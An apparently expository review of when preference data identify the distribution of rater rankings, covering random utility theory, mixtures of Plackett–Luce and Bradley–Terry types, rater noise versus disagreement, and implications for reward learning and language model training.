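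Two distributions of rankings produce the same choices on every menu if and only if they agree on all of these shares. The polynomials can also be used to test the model, because a share can't be negative. Suppose the only responses are a, c and d, and c gets 40% of the choices against d but 45% when a is also available. The polynomial for c on the menu of c and d is then 40% − 45% = −5%, so no distribution of rankings could have produced the data.

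Sher and colleagues show that the choices identify the share of people who rank a given response first, second, third and so on, so each response has the same average rank in Fishburn's two populations. The choices also identify some preferences between whole menus. If two language models each write a batch of responses, the share of people whose favourite is in a particular batch equals the share who choose from that batch when both are available together. They also show that this extends to rankings of three batches, but not in general to four.

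### Two in, two out

Turansick shows when the distribution is unique, using a diagram from Fiorini (2004). The diagram starts from the full set of responses. Each person removes their favourite, then their next favourite, and so on until nothing is left. Every ranking is therefore a path through smaller and smaller sets. The choices identify $q(x,A)$, the share of people who remove $x$ from the set $A$.

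In Fishburn's example, everyone passes through the set {c, d}. Half reach it by removing a and then b, and half by removing b and then a. From there, half remove c first and half remove d first. We know how many people take each step, but not how many of those who removed a first go on to remove c before d. Turansick calls this structure "two-in and two-out".

His theorem is that the distribution is unique if and only if the diagram contains no such structure. The structure is a pair of paths that reach a common set from different sets and later separate, where people take every step on both paths. The paths may share several steps in between. The problem arises when two rankings in the population have the same responses in their top group, but order both that group and the remaining responses differently. This can't happen with three responses, because one of the two groups would have only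 one member.

The theorem implies that the distribution is never unique when there are four or more responses and at least some people hold each possible ranking. Turansick proves that choices from every menu identify which rankings are present only when they identify the whole distribution, so finding the rankings without their shares is no easier.

### Swaps and bounds

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, prove that two distributions of rankings give the same choice probabilities on every menu if and only if a finite sequence of swaps turns one into the other. A swap exchanges the lower parts of two rankings that have the same top group. For example, abcd and badc both have a and b in the top two places, so they can become abdc and bacd. The swap moves an equal share of the population from each of the old rankings to the new ones.

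With four responses there are six independent swaps, one for each possible top two, which accounts for the difference between 23 free parameters and 17 probabilities. With more responses, it may take several swaps to get from one population to another. One of their examples has six responses and two equivalent populations, each with three equally common rankings, and getting from one population to the other takes two swaps.

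They also show how much uncertainty swaps can create about a group's size. In their example, voters rank four transport policies: regional rail (a), buses and subways (b), congestion pricing (c) and bicycle lanes (d). Suburban commuters rank them abdc and make up 37.5% of voters.

| Distribution | abcd | badc | abdc | bacd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual population | 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Fewest suburban commuters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |
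| Most suburban commuters | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

All three distributions produce the same votes on every menu, so the share of suburban commuters is only partially identified, between 25% and 62.5%. Pairwise votes alone give the same range here, because every voter prefers both a and b to both c and d.

Sher and colleagues had already given a general way to compute such ranges. They treat the share of each ranking as an unknown and require the shares to be non-negative, sum to one and reproduce the observed choice probabilities. They then find the largest and smallest possible share of the group of interest. Every condition is linear, so standard linear-programming software can solve the problem, at least when the number of responses is small. The method works for any collection of menus, including one that contains only pairs.

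Larger menus can greatly narrow the range of possible shares. Suppose all 24 rankings of four responses are equally common, so each has a share of 4.2%. With pairwise comparisons alone, the share of the ranking abcd could be anything from 0 to 50%. Choices from every menu narrow that range to between 0 and 8.3%.

### Restrictions that make the answer unique

Many economists obtain a unique distribution by assuming more about people's rankings. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu (2017) assume that preferences are single-crossing, which means that the responses have a natural order, such as from short to long, and that people can be lined up so that, for any two responses, everyone after the first person who prefers the shorter one also prefers it.

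Suppose response a is short, b is medium and c is long. If 30% of people prefer a to b, 50% prefer a to c and 60% prefer b to c, then single-crossing preferences imply that 30% have the ranking abc, 20% bac, 10% bca and 40% cba. The assumption is that people can be ordered from those who favor short responses to those who favor long ones, with preferences on each pair switching only once. Pairwise comparisons are then enough to recover the distribution, because each win rate gives the point where preferences switch. Without the assumption, the share of abc could be anywhere from 0 to 30% given the same comparisons.

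Chambers and Turansick show that a single-crossing population can contain at most $n(n-1)/2+1$ different rankings of $n$ responses, which is 7 of the 24 possible rankings when there are four responses. Single-crossing is plausible if people disagree only about length, but much less so if they also disagree about tone and caution. Some choice data are consistent with the random utility model but not with any single-crossing population.

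The assumed order can also determine which population is recovered. In Fishburn's example, the consistent population is the only single-crossing explanation if the order is a, b, c, d, but the switching population is the only one for the same choices if the order is a, b, d, c.

Caradonna and Turansick propose a weaker condition, "swap-progressivity", which uses an assumed order to select exactly one distribution for any data that fit the random utility model. That distribution may not be the true one. When they order the transport policies by cost, their method selects the distribution with 62.5% suburban commuters, but the actual share in the example is 37.5%.

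Suleymanov (2024) makes the distribution unique by assuming statistical independence, as Caradonna and Turansick (2024) explain in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*. Among people with the same top-ranked group of responses, the order within that group must be independent of the order of the rest. In Fishburn's example, this assumption gives each of the four rankings a 25% share. As the utility gap between accurate and inaccurate answers grows, the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, approaches the same distribution. Fishburn's choices are therefore compatible with at least three distributions, each unique under a different assumption.

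Other restrictions limit which rankings can exist. Chambers and Turansick prove that, for $n$ responses, such a restriction can guarantee uniqueness only if it allows at most $(n-2)2^{n-1}+2$ rankings. This limit is 18 of the 24 possible rankings for four responses, 50 of 120 for five, and less than 0.5% of all rankings for nine. Allowing only a few latent types meets the limit, but that alone doesn't guarantee identification.

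Sher and colleagues show that assuming everyone prefers more of certain qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, is not generally enough to recover the distribution of rankings. Recovery fails whenever there are four responses and none is at least as good as any of the others on every quality, because the assumption then allows people to rank those four in any order.

The distribution can also be uniquely recovered when the options include lotteries, such as a 50% chance of response A and a 50% chance of response C. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) prove this for people who maximize expected utility. In Lin's version of the proof, choices between a lottery and slightly altered versions of it reveal how each weighted sum of a person's utilities for the responses is distributed across people. Together, the distributions of these sums determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

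The result does not always hold without expected utility. Lin shows that it still holds if people also differ in how much they dislike disappointment. But it can fail with four or more prizes under weighted expected utility, which gives each prize a weight as well as a utility. An earlier version, *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020), reported uniqueness for weighted utility without limiting the number of prizes.

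Money can play a similar role. Sher and colleagues show that if utility from money adds to utility from the chosen option, and prices vary independently over a wide enough range, choices identify the full distribution of what people would pay for each option. Cash bonuses for raters could again serve this purpose, but pairwise comparison datasets for language models normally contain neither bonuses nor lotteries.

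### Choices linked to the same person

Fishburn's populations are easy to tell apart if each rater compares a with b and also c with d, and each rater's two choices are recorded together. Everyone who picks a also picks c in the consistent population, but picks d in the switching population.

Panel data follow the same people over time. Sher and colleagues point out that if each person keeps the same ranking and compares every pair, their choices reveal the whole ranking, and counting the people with each ranking gives the distribution. A survey that asks for complete rankings gives the distribution directly. Less data may be enough, since Lin cites a proof by Dutta, Masatlioglu and Mu (2026) that recorded paths of binary choices identify the distribution. For lotteries, Lin (2020) argues that linked choices from a few menus may restore uniqueness for some classes of preference.

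These solutions work only if each person keeps the same ranking from one choice to the next. If people drew a new ranking independently for every choice, the probability of a sequence of choices would be the product of the separate choice probabilities, and knowing which choices came from the same person would add no information. Complete rankings would still reveal the distribution, because each one comes from a single draw.

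### Lasting disagreement, noise and having no preference

Real raters are partly consistent and partly erratic, and sometimes they have no preference. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study how much pairwise labels reveal about this behavior for a single pair of responses. In their model, each rater has a stable type, and on each occasion prefers the first response (+1), prefers the second (−1) or gives a non-binary answer (0). Non-binary answers include ties, refusals, abstentions and cases where the rater finds the responses incomparable. The model doesn't assume that raters have rankings or utilities.

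For each rater, let $m$ be the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, and let $a$ be the probability of 0. Three quantities describe the population:

- $\mu$, the average of $m$, is the overall direction of preference.
- $\tau$, the variance of $m$ across raters, measures persistent disagreement.
- $\alpha$, the average of $a$, is the share of non-binary responses.

Many interfaces require raters to pick one response. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater without a preference then picks at random, with equal probability. The first response wins with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, so anonymous labels identify $\mu$. For the other two quantities, they imply only that

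$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

The upper limits hold because $|m|$ can't exceed $1-a$ for any rater. Averaging over raters gives the limit on $\alpha$. Since $m$ lies between −1 and 1, $m^2$ can't exceed $1-a$ either, so the average of $m^2$, which equals $\tau+\mu^2$, is at most $1-\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination inside these limits is possible. For instance, if the first response wins 60% of the time, $\mu$ is 0.2, and non-binary responses could make up anything from 0 to 80% of the total. If there are none, $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

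A 50–50 split leaves the most room for different explanations. Saravanan and colleagues describe three extreme worlds that produce it:

| World | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two raters disagree | Same rater, asked twice, disagrees | Non-binary when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers between the responses | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer each response | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
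| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might want to average out the noise when raters waver, personalize the model when they firmly disagree with each other, and ask for more information when they have no preference. The developer can't choose among these responses using anonymous labels alone. If two of these situations produce the same win rate, any test that uses only anonymous labels to distinguish them must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

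Asking the same rater twice recovers persistent disagreement. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two answers, coded as +1 or −1, then

$$\tau = \mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}),$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. When the first response wins 60% of the time, two raters disagree 48% of the time. If raters contradict themselves 20% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.56. This also lowers the upper limit on non-binary responses from 80% to 40%, but it doesn't determine their share.

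If raters can abstain, the share $\alpha$ can be measured directly as the rate at which they do. The abstention rate doesn't determine $\tau$ exactly, because a population that abstains 20% of the time could be divided or merely erratic in its other answers. Repeats and abstentions together identify all three quantities.

Estimating $\tau$ and $\alpha$ precisely can take a lot of data. Suppose a developer sets a threshold for each, and both true values for one pair of responses are at least 0.1 from their thresholds. The bounds of Saravanan and colleagues guarantee a correct classification with 95% probability from about 61,300 anonymous labels, 15,300 repeated pairs of labels and 960 labels with abstention allowed. These amounts may be far more than necessary.

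The simulations used much less data: 512 anonymous labels per pair of responses and between 2 and 64 of each richer kind. Noisy, divided and non-binary cases had the same win rates, so a rule based on anonymous labels alone did about as well as chance. Adding repeats identified the divided cases but didn't separate non-binary cases from noisy ones. Adding abstentions identified the non-binary cases but didn't separate divided cases from noisy ones. Only a rule that used both reliably identified all three. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so the results test the mathematics but not how well the method would work with people.

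Human raters might break the assumptions. A rater's two answers are supposed to be independent given the rater's type, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make disagreement look more persistent than it is. Raters without a preference may favour the longer response or the one on the left, in which case anonymous labels no longer identify even $\mu$. Saravanan and colleagues also caution that persistent disagreement may reflect different readings of the instructions rather than different values, and that $\alpha$ doesn't separate ties from refusals.

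Even perfect measurements of this kind would not distinguish Fishburn's consistent and switching populations. In both populations, $\tau$ is 1 for the comparisons of a with b and c with d, and nobody abstains. Repeating a question shows whether a rater's preference on that pair is stable. Finding out which preferences occur together requires linking the same rater's answers to different questions.

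## Does assuming a small number of preference types make them recoverable?

Choices often fail to determine a distribution of rankings because so many rankings are possible. Many researchers therefore assume that raters belong to a few latent types, such as people who like brief answers and people who like thorough ones, and that everyone of the same type has the same utilities. Statisticians call this a finite mixture. Nobody observes a rater's type, so the probability of any record is an average over the types:

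$$P(\text{record}) = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \alpha_r\, P(\text{record} \mid \text{type } r)$$

Here $k$ is the number of types and $\alpha_r$ is the share of raters who belong to type $r$. Recovering the mixture means finding these shares and each type's utilities. Swapping the names "type 1" and "type 2" does not change the population, so researchers ask only for identifiability up to relabelling.

Whether a small number of preference types can be recovered depends heavily on what each record contains. Henry Teicher proved in 1963 that two different finite mixtures of normal distributions never produce the same distribution of data. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) explain in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that his theorems cover numerical measurements and types that come from a finite list of candidates, but not rankings whose underlying utilities can take any value. Anonymous answers to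 a single yes/no question are much less informative than numerical measurements, because many different mixtures fit the same win rate.

### Several answers from each rater

A theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 shows how linked answers help. Suppose each rater answers three questions, and the answers are independent of one another among raters of the same type. For each question, imagine a table with one row per type, listing how likely that type is to give each possible answer. The table's Kruskal rank $\kappa$ is the largest number such that any $\kappa$ of its rows are linearly independent. If

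$$\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + \kappa_3 \ge 2k + 2,$$

the frequencies of the combined answers determine the shares and all three tables, up to relabelling.

With two types, the right-hand side is 6. A yes/no question contributes 2 to the left-hand side if the types differ in how often they say yes, so three such questions are enough. Three answers have eight possible combinations, so there are seven free frequencies. This matches the seven unknowns, which are three probabilities for each type and one share. Two answers give only three free frequencies for five unknowns.

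*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) extends the theorem by treating several answers as one. For example, two yes/no answers are treated as one answer with four possible values. For $k$ types, the rule requires $2\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 1$ yes/no answers per rater, which is three for two types and five for four types. With four types, two pairs of answers contribute 4 each and the fifth answer contributes 2, which gives the total of 10 that Kruskal's condition requires. Asking the same question repeatedly would require seven answers for four types instead of five.

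The rule guarantees generic identifiability, which means the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible populations, just as a line has no area. One exception is a population whose two types give the same answers to one of the three questions. The rule does not follow from counting unknowns, because three types and four yes/no answers give 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, yet those frequencies do not determine the types.

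For preferences, each yes/no answer can be a pairwise comparison, and the comparisons can concern different prompts. The argument requires answers to be independent within each type, but it doesn't require Bradley–Terry or even consistent rankings. If people who like brief responses also differ in how much they care about tone, a model may need extra types to explain the remaining correlations. The records must also show which answers came from the same rater. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that large preference datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons per person.

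### Complete rankings of a few responses

A complete ranking links several comparisons, even if each rater supplies only one ranking. Zhao and colleagues study types that follow the Plackett–Luce model. A rater of a given type picks the top response with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

They prove that $k$ Plackett–Luce types are not identifiable when there are $2k-1$ responses or fewer. Their proof uses types that are indifferent between all the responses except one, A. The only informative feature of a ranking is then A's position. With at most $2k-1$ positions, the position probabilities of any $2k$ such types are linearly dependent, and Zhao and colleagues show how to use this dependence to build two populations of $k$ types each with identical rankings. Here is an example with two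 types and three responses:

| Population | A first | A second | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% rank A first with probability 0.4, 30% with probability 0.8 | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| 20% rank A first with probability 0.2, 80% with probability 0.6 | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

In the first population, every type prefers A to the other two responses. In the second, a fifth of raters like A less than the other two responses. No number of complete rankings can distinguish the two populations.

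Two types are always identifiable with four or more responses. For larger numbers of types, Zhao and colleagues prove generic identifiability with $n \ge 6$ responses and at most $\lfloor (n-2)/2 \rfloor!$ types. That allows two types with six responses, six types with eight and 24 types with ten. The proof applies Kruskal's theorem to separate groups of responses. Within a Plackett–Luce type, the relative orders of A and B, of C and D, and of E and F are independent, so one ranking of six responses contains the three independent comparisons that two types require.

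These limits can affect published findings. Gormley and Murphy (2008) fitted four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted them as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues note that four types are not identifiable with five candidates and that their generic identifiability result doesn't cover this case. A different set of blocs may therefore explain the votes equally well.

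### Pairwise comparisons alone

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairwise comparisons of at least five responses generically identify two Bradley–Terry types. This seems to conflict with *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019), which proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify two types, however many responses are compared, even if the data also include some raters' favourites from the full set.

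Both results are correct. A single pair of equivalent populations makes a model non-identifiable under Zhao and Xia's strict definition, whereas generic identifiability allows such exceptions if they have no volume. The limit of $2k-1$ responses is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because for two types the limit rules out three responses or fewer and the theorem applies to five or more.

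| Responses | Unknowns for two types | Pairwise win rates | Free frequencies of complete rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 119 |

With two preference types and $n$ responses, the unknowns are $n-1$ utility gaps for each type and the share of the population that belongs to the first type. Four responses give seven unknowns but only six pairwise win rates, so the win rates can't identify both types and the share, though complete rankings can. Five responses give nine unknowns and ten win rates.

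An extra equation doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations. They proved that if one suitable test case has a certain number of solutions, almost every population has the same number. Their test case had five responses and two types, and algebra software found only the true solution and the same solution with the two types' labels swapped. They then extended the result to larger sets of responses, where each new response adds two unknowns and at least five win rates. They did not prove a result for three or more types, but counting unknowns shows that three types would require at least seven responses and four types at least nine.

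The exceptions include types with exactly opposite utilities. If 70% of raters have one set of utilities and 30% have the opposite set, every win rate is the same as in a population where 40% have the majority's utilities and 60% are indifferent. Exact opposites may be rare, but populations close to an exception are hard to learn from finite data. If 51% of raters have one set of utilities and 49% have roughly the opposite, every win rate will be close to 50%. Estimating the win rate for one pair with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 250,000 comparisons.

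### Types that extend across prompts

These theorems concern a fixed set of items that many people compare. But *ResponseRank* notes that in language model training, each item is typically a unique prompt–response pair.

The results change if each type's utilities for one prompt are unrelated to its utilities for another. Suppose there are two types, with the same shares throughout the dataset, and raters compare every pair among four responses to each prompt. Each prompt adds six unknown utility gaps, three for each type, and six win rates. The first type's share is also unknown, so there is one more unknown than there are win rates, however many prompts are added. With only two responses per prompt, the shortfall grows by one each time, because a prompt adds two unknowns and one win rate.

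Five responses per prompt are generically enough to find both types' utilities for each prompt, but we still have to match the types across prompts. If one type makes up 70% of raters for every prompt, we can group the utilities that have a 70% share. If the types are equally common, we can't match them from anonymous comparisons. This is the same problem as in Fishburn's example.

Sharing parameters across prompts can solve both problems. If utility is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, two types have $2d+1$ unknowns in total, and each new prompt adds information about the same weights. The theorems about separate item utilities do not show whether a mixture of neural reward models is identifiable.

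### Opposite weights and a third option

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, analyse the case where the features are known. A rater's utility is $\beta^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi(x,y)$ lists the features of response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\beta$ contains the rater's weights. The weights can have any distribution across raters. They assume infinitely many raters, each making one choice.

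In this setting, binary comparisons do not identify the distribution of weights. If half the raters have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever $\beta$ is.

The amount of ambiguity depends on how many raters have opposites. Equal numbers of raters with weights $\beta$ and $-\beta$ cancel out, so we can replace them with any other balanced group, or with indifferent raters, without changing any win rates. With a finite number of types and features that vary freely, this is the only ambiguity, because the choice curves of types that are neither opposite nor indifferent are linearly independent. A population of a few types with no opposites and no indifferent raters is therefore identifiable from binary comparisons, which agrees with the result of Zhang and colleagues.

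Recovery is more likely to be a problem when preferences vary continuously across the population. Suppose brevity is the only feature and its weight is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. About 15.9% of raters have negative weights, and their choices cancel out those of an equal number of raters with positive weights of the same size. Binary comparisons therefore cannot determine the weights of 31.7% of the population.

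A third option removes the ambiguity. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari (2012), which shows that choices of the best of three or more options identify the distribution under three conditions:

- The features take all values in some region around zero.
- Raters' weights are independent of the options they see.
- The moments of the distribution do not grow too quickly.

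Choices among three responses can distinguish populations that look identical in pairwise comparisons. Suppose the responses have brevity scores of 1, 0 and −1. If half the raters give brevity a weight of 2 and half give it a weight of −2, the middle response gets 11.7% of the choices. With weights of 1 and −1 it gets 24.5%, and if everyone is indifferent it gets a third. In all three cases, the raters split 50–50 on every pair.

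Three options are enough here even though complete rankings of three responses do not always identify two Plackett–Luce types. The results differ because Fox and colleagues assume the same weights apply to an unlimited variety of menus, while Zhao and colleagues consider rankings of one fixed set.

Chidambaram and colleagues also consider asking each rater many binary questions. Finding one person's weights exactly requires knowing their choice probabilities for at least as many different comparisons as there are features, which is impractical for a complex reward model. But if there are only a few types, the rule of Allman and colleagues implies that a handful of answers linked to each rater can identify the types without revealing each person's weights.

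To test the value of a third option, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters who chose between personality descriptions. Two types had exactly opposite weights and made up 30% of raters each, while a third type made up the other 40%. Each rater made one choice. The researchers used EM-DPO, which trains one policy per type with expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating who belongs to each type and refitting the types. They measured how accurately the best-matching policy predicted each type's choices:

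| Training data | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Larger dataset with true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option improved the results for the opposite types, as the theory predicts, but they remained far below the results with known types. A choice among three options also provides more information per record than a choice between two, so better identification may not explain all of the improvement.

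*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a position paper for the ICML machine learning conference, argues more broadly that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pairwise data from the whole population cannot identify both the subgroups' shares and their preferences, regardless of sample size. In a simulation with two opposing groups and five attributes, a single Bradley–Terry model learned weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the population's choices but 0.06 to 0.07 for each group's.

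The simulation shows that a model can fit a population well while predicting each group badly. It doesn't establish the broader claim, because a single utility function can't represent two opposing groups even when a mixture model could identify them. Zhang and colleagues show that conflict alone doesn't prevent identification. Still, a good overall fit doesn't show whether a population is one of the exceptions, so it is useful to disclose, as the position paper proposes, the composition of the subgroups, the results for each one, and how much the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture.

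### Adding responses that nobody ranked

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the limit of $2k-1$ responses by having a language model write more responses. They first demonstrated the problem on synthetic data. Each response was a list of $k$ integers, and type $c$ ranked responses by the $c$-th integer. They used EM to train Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model, on these rankings and measured how often it assigned a ranking to the correct type. With pairwise comparisons and three or four types, it did about as well as random guessing, even with 100,000 comparisons. It was much more accurate with longer rankings.

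This test combines two problems: learning what the types are and working out which type produced a given ranking. Suppose the integers are independent and never tie. Someone who knew the types perfectly could match a single comparison to the correct type only 58% of the time with three types and 47% with four, because several types would often make the same choice. With four types and rankings of four responses, the limit rises to 94%. Some of the improvement from longer rankings would therefore occur even if the types were already known. The near-random results for pairs are well below these limits, so the model failed to learn the types, but the cause could be either poor optimization or non-identifiability.

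The full method, MoPLEx, also trains one ranking model per type with EM. Li and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, treating four scoring criteria as types, and on Persona, treating 12 demographic profiles as types. Each UltraFeedback record is a ranking of four responses, while each Persona record is a comparison of only two.

| Measure | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Records assigned to the correct type, best earlier mixture method | 27.2% | 19.6% |
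| Records assigned to the correct type, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, best earlier method | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

These are large gains, but the Persona result can't come from the preference labels alone if the profiles are equally common. A pairwise comparison has two possible outcomes, and for each outcome, a guess can be right for at most one of the 12 types. If the prompts and responses contain no clues about the profile, no method can assign more than 2 in 12 comparisons correctly, or 16.7%. The 57.1% accuracy suggests that the text helps reveal the profile. Such clues are useful, but they break Chidambaram and colleagues' assumption that raters' preferences are independent of what they see.

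MoPLEx lengthens each ranking by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them all below the original responses, in no particular order. Li and colleagues state that this makes $k$ types identifiable if there are at least two original responses and at least $k$ generated ones, and the generated responses have different utilities within each type.

These conditions are not sufficient. Zhao and Xia proved that if rankings list only the top responses in order, $k$ types are not identifiable when the number of ordered responses plus one is at most $2k-1$. Adding more responses at the bottom makes no difference. Their counterexamples use ties, and requiring different utilities for the generated responses doesn't exclude all of these. Consider two original responses and two generated ones, X and Y, and suppose every type is indifferent between Y and the two originals. The following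 populations produce every ordered top two equally often:

| Population | X first | X second |
|---|---|---|
| 72% rank X first with probability 0.4, 28% with probability 0.8 | 51.2% | 26.4% |
| 22% rank X first with probability 0.2, 78% with probability 0.6 | 51.2% | 26.4% |

X and Y have different utilities in all four types, so the stated conditions hold, but the data do not identify the types. The proof by Li and colleagues does not rule this out because, in one case, it wrongly concludes that all the rows of a matrix are independent after assuming that some are combinations of others.

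A corrected theorem might exclude such ties, but the method would still have a more basic problem. The proof uses the probability that raters put a generated response first, but in the actual procedure raters never rank the generated responses. The algorithm always puts them last.

In Fishburn's example, any ranking of three of the four responses is equally common in both populations. If we add a generated response G to the end of every ranking, "A, B, C" becomes "A, B, C, G" in both. The longer rankings are still equally common in both, so they can't distinguish the populations either.

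In general, if two populations produce the same original rankings, they also produce the same rankings after the algorithm adds responses at the bottom. Any additional identification would therefore have to come from the assumption that the generated responses rank last, not from the raters. This assumption doesn't help if each response has its own free utility. The fit then keeps improving as the utilities of the generated responses fall, and it approaches the fit to the original rankings, with the same ambiguity.

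In a neural network, the added responses can affect the result because lowering their utilities also changes the utilities of similar text. Training on them makes every type favor the original responses over the base model's. This may improve predictions, but it provides no direct evidence about how the types differ.

Li and colleagues support the assumption by scoring the generated responses with ranking models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion. Over 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two places. The remaining responses, up to 19%, may be in the wrong position. These errors could also be concentrated in one preference type. If some raters like the plain style of the base model, placing its responses last would hide the preference that distinguishes those raters.

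The experiments also suggest that MoPLEx's success depends more on using several preference types than on the generated responses. The full method ranked 75.0% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 63.3% for the best earlier method. Without the generated responses, accuracy fell to 70.7%, so they account for 4.3 points of the 11.7-point gain. That figure is uncertain because Li and colleagues ran each version only three times, with standard deviations between 2.6 and 2.9 points. A single Plackett–Luce model with generated responses reached only 65.5%, which is 9.5 points below the full method.

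## Can preference models that fit equally well call for different trained models?

Ambiguity in the recovered preferences affects training only if the preference models that fit equally well have different best policies. For example, the utilities for each prompt are recovered only up to an added constant, which doesn't change the best policy.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this observation into a general test. Let $f(R)$ stand for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce with unlimited sampling, and $g(R)$ for whatever the developer wants to compute from $R$, such as its best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if, for every two reward functions,

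$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The developer then doesn't need to know which reward function is the true one, because all the candidates lead to the same result.

We can apply the test to a single prompt. Suppose the data are either Bradley–Terry win rates or labels from a rater who always picks the response with the higher utility:

| Change to the utilities | Win rates change? | Error-free labels change? | Top response changes? | Best KL-regularized policy changes? |
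|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to all of them | No | No | No | No |
| Double all of them | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stretch some gaps but keep the order | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Error-free labels are enough to train a policy that always gives the top response, but not one that has to balance reward against divergence from a reference policy, because that balance depends on the size of the reward gaps between responses.

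Skalse and colleagues study a more general setting, in which an agent takes a series of actions and can receive a reward at every step. They find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data doesn't prevent finding an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of preference, which is not enough when actions have uncertain results. For example, two people who both prefer A to B and B to C may still disagree about whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C.

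Ambiguity about rewards that is harmless in one environment can matter in a new one. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 11 and −9, so an expert who maximizes average reward would behave identically in both cases. If the outcome probabilities change, the first average stays at 1, but the second rises to 9 when the first outcome is 90% likely and falls to −7 when it is 10% likely. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data determine only such averages, the reward functions that fit the data can imply any average wherever the outcome probabilities change.

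Noisy comparisons of the outcomes themselves would distinguish these two reward functions, but would give no information about events that can't occur in the training environment. For language models, the constant for each prompt can matter when a developer uses the reward model for a new purpose. If the developer uses it to select the best thousand prompt–response pairs from a mixed dataset, the constants influence which prompts remain.

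### The same win rate with opposite best policies

Differences between raters can cause trouble even without a change of setting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students about college. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid program, while most of the chatbot's users have higher incomes and would rather read something else. Let response B mention the grant and response A leave it out, and suppose that every rater's choices follow Bradley–Terry. Here are two possible populations:

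| World | Share of raters | Chance of preferring A | Utility of A minus utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 60% | 0.405 |
| Two | 80% | 74.95% | 1.096 |
| Two | 20% | 0.2% | −6.213 |

A wins 60% of anonymous comparisons in both worlds. In world one, A's average utility is 0.41 higher than B's. In world two, A's average utility minus B's is 0.8 × 1.096 − 0.2 × 6.213, or about −0.37, so B has the higher average.

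Suppose the developer wants to maximize average utility with $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference policy gives each response half the time. The best policy gives A 98.3% of the time in world one and 2.5% of the time in world two. The developer can't find out which policy is right by collecting more anonymous labels for this pair.

The conclusion that B is better in world two depends on strong assumptions. With the normal link instead of the logistic one, B's advantage shrinks to 0.04, because the average depends heavily on how the link treats choices that are almost certain. A large Bradley–Terry gap also means only that someone chooses very consistently. The 20% may care a lot about the grant, or they may read more carefully than everyone else. Interpreting consistency as strength of preference is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

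Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity. When there is hidden context, no deterministic algorithm can always recover even the order of responses by average utility, however many comparisons of each pair it gets.

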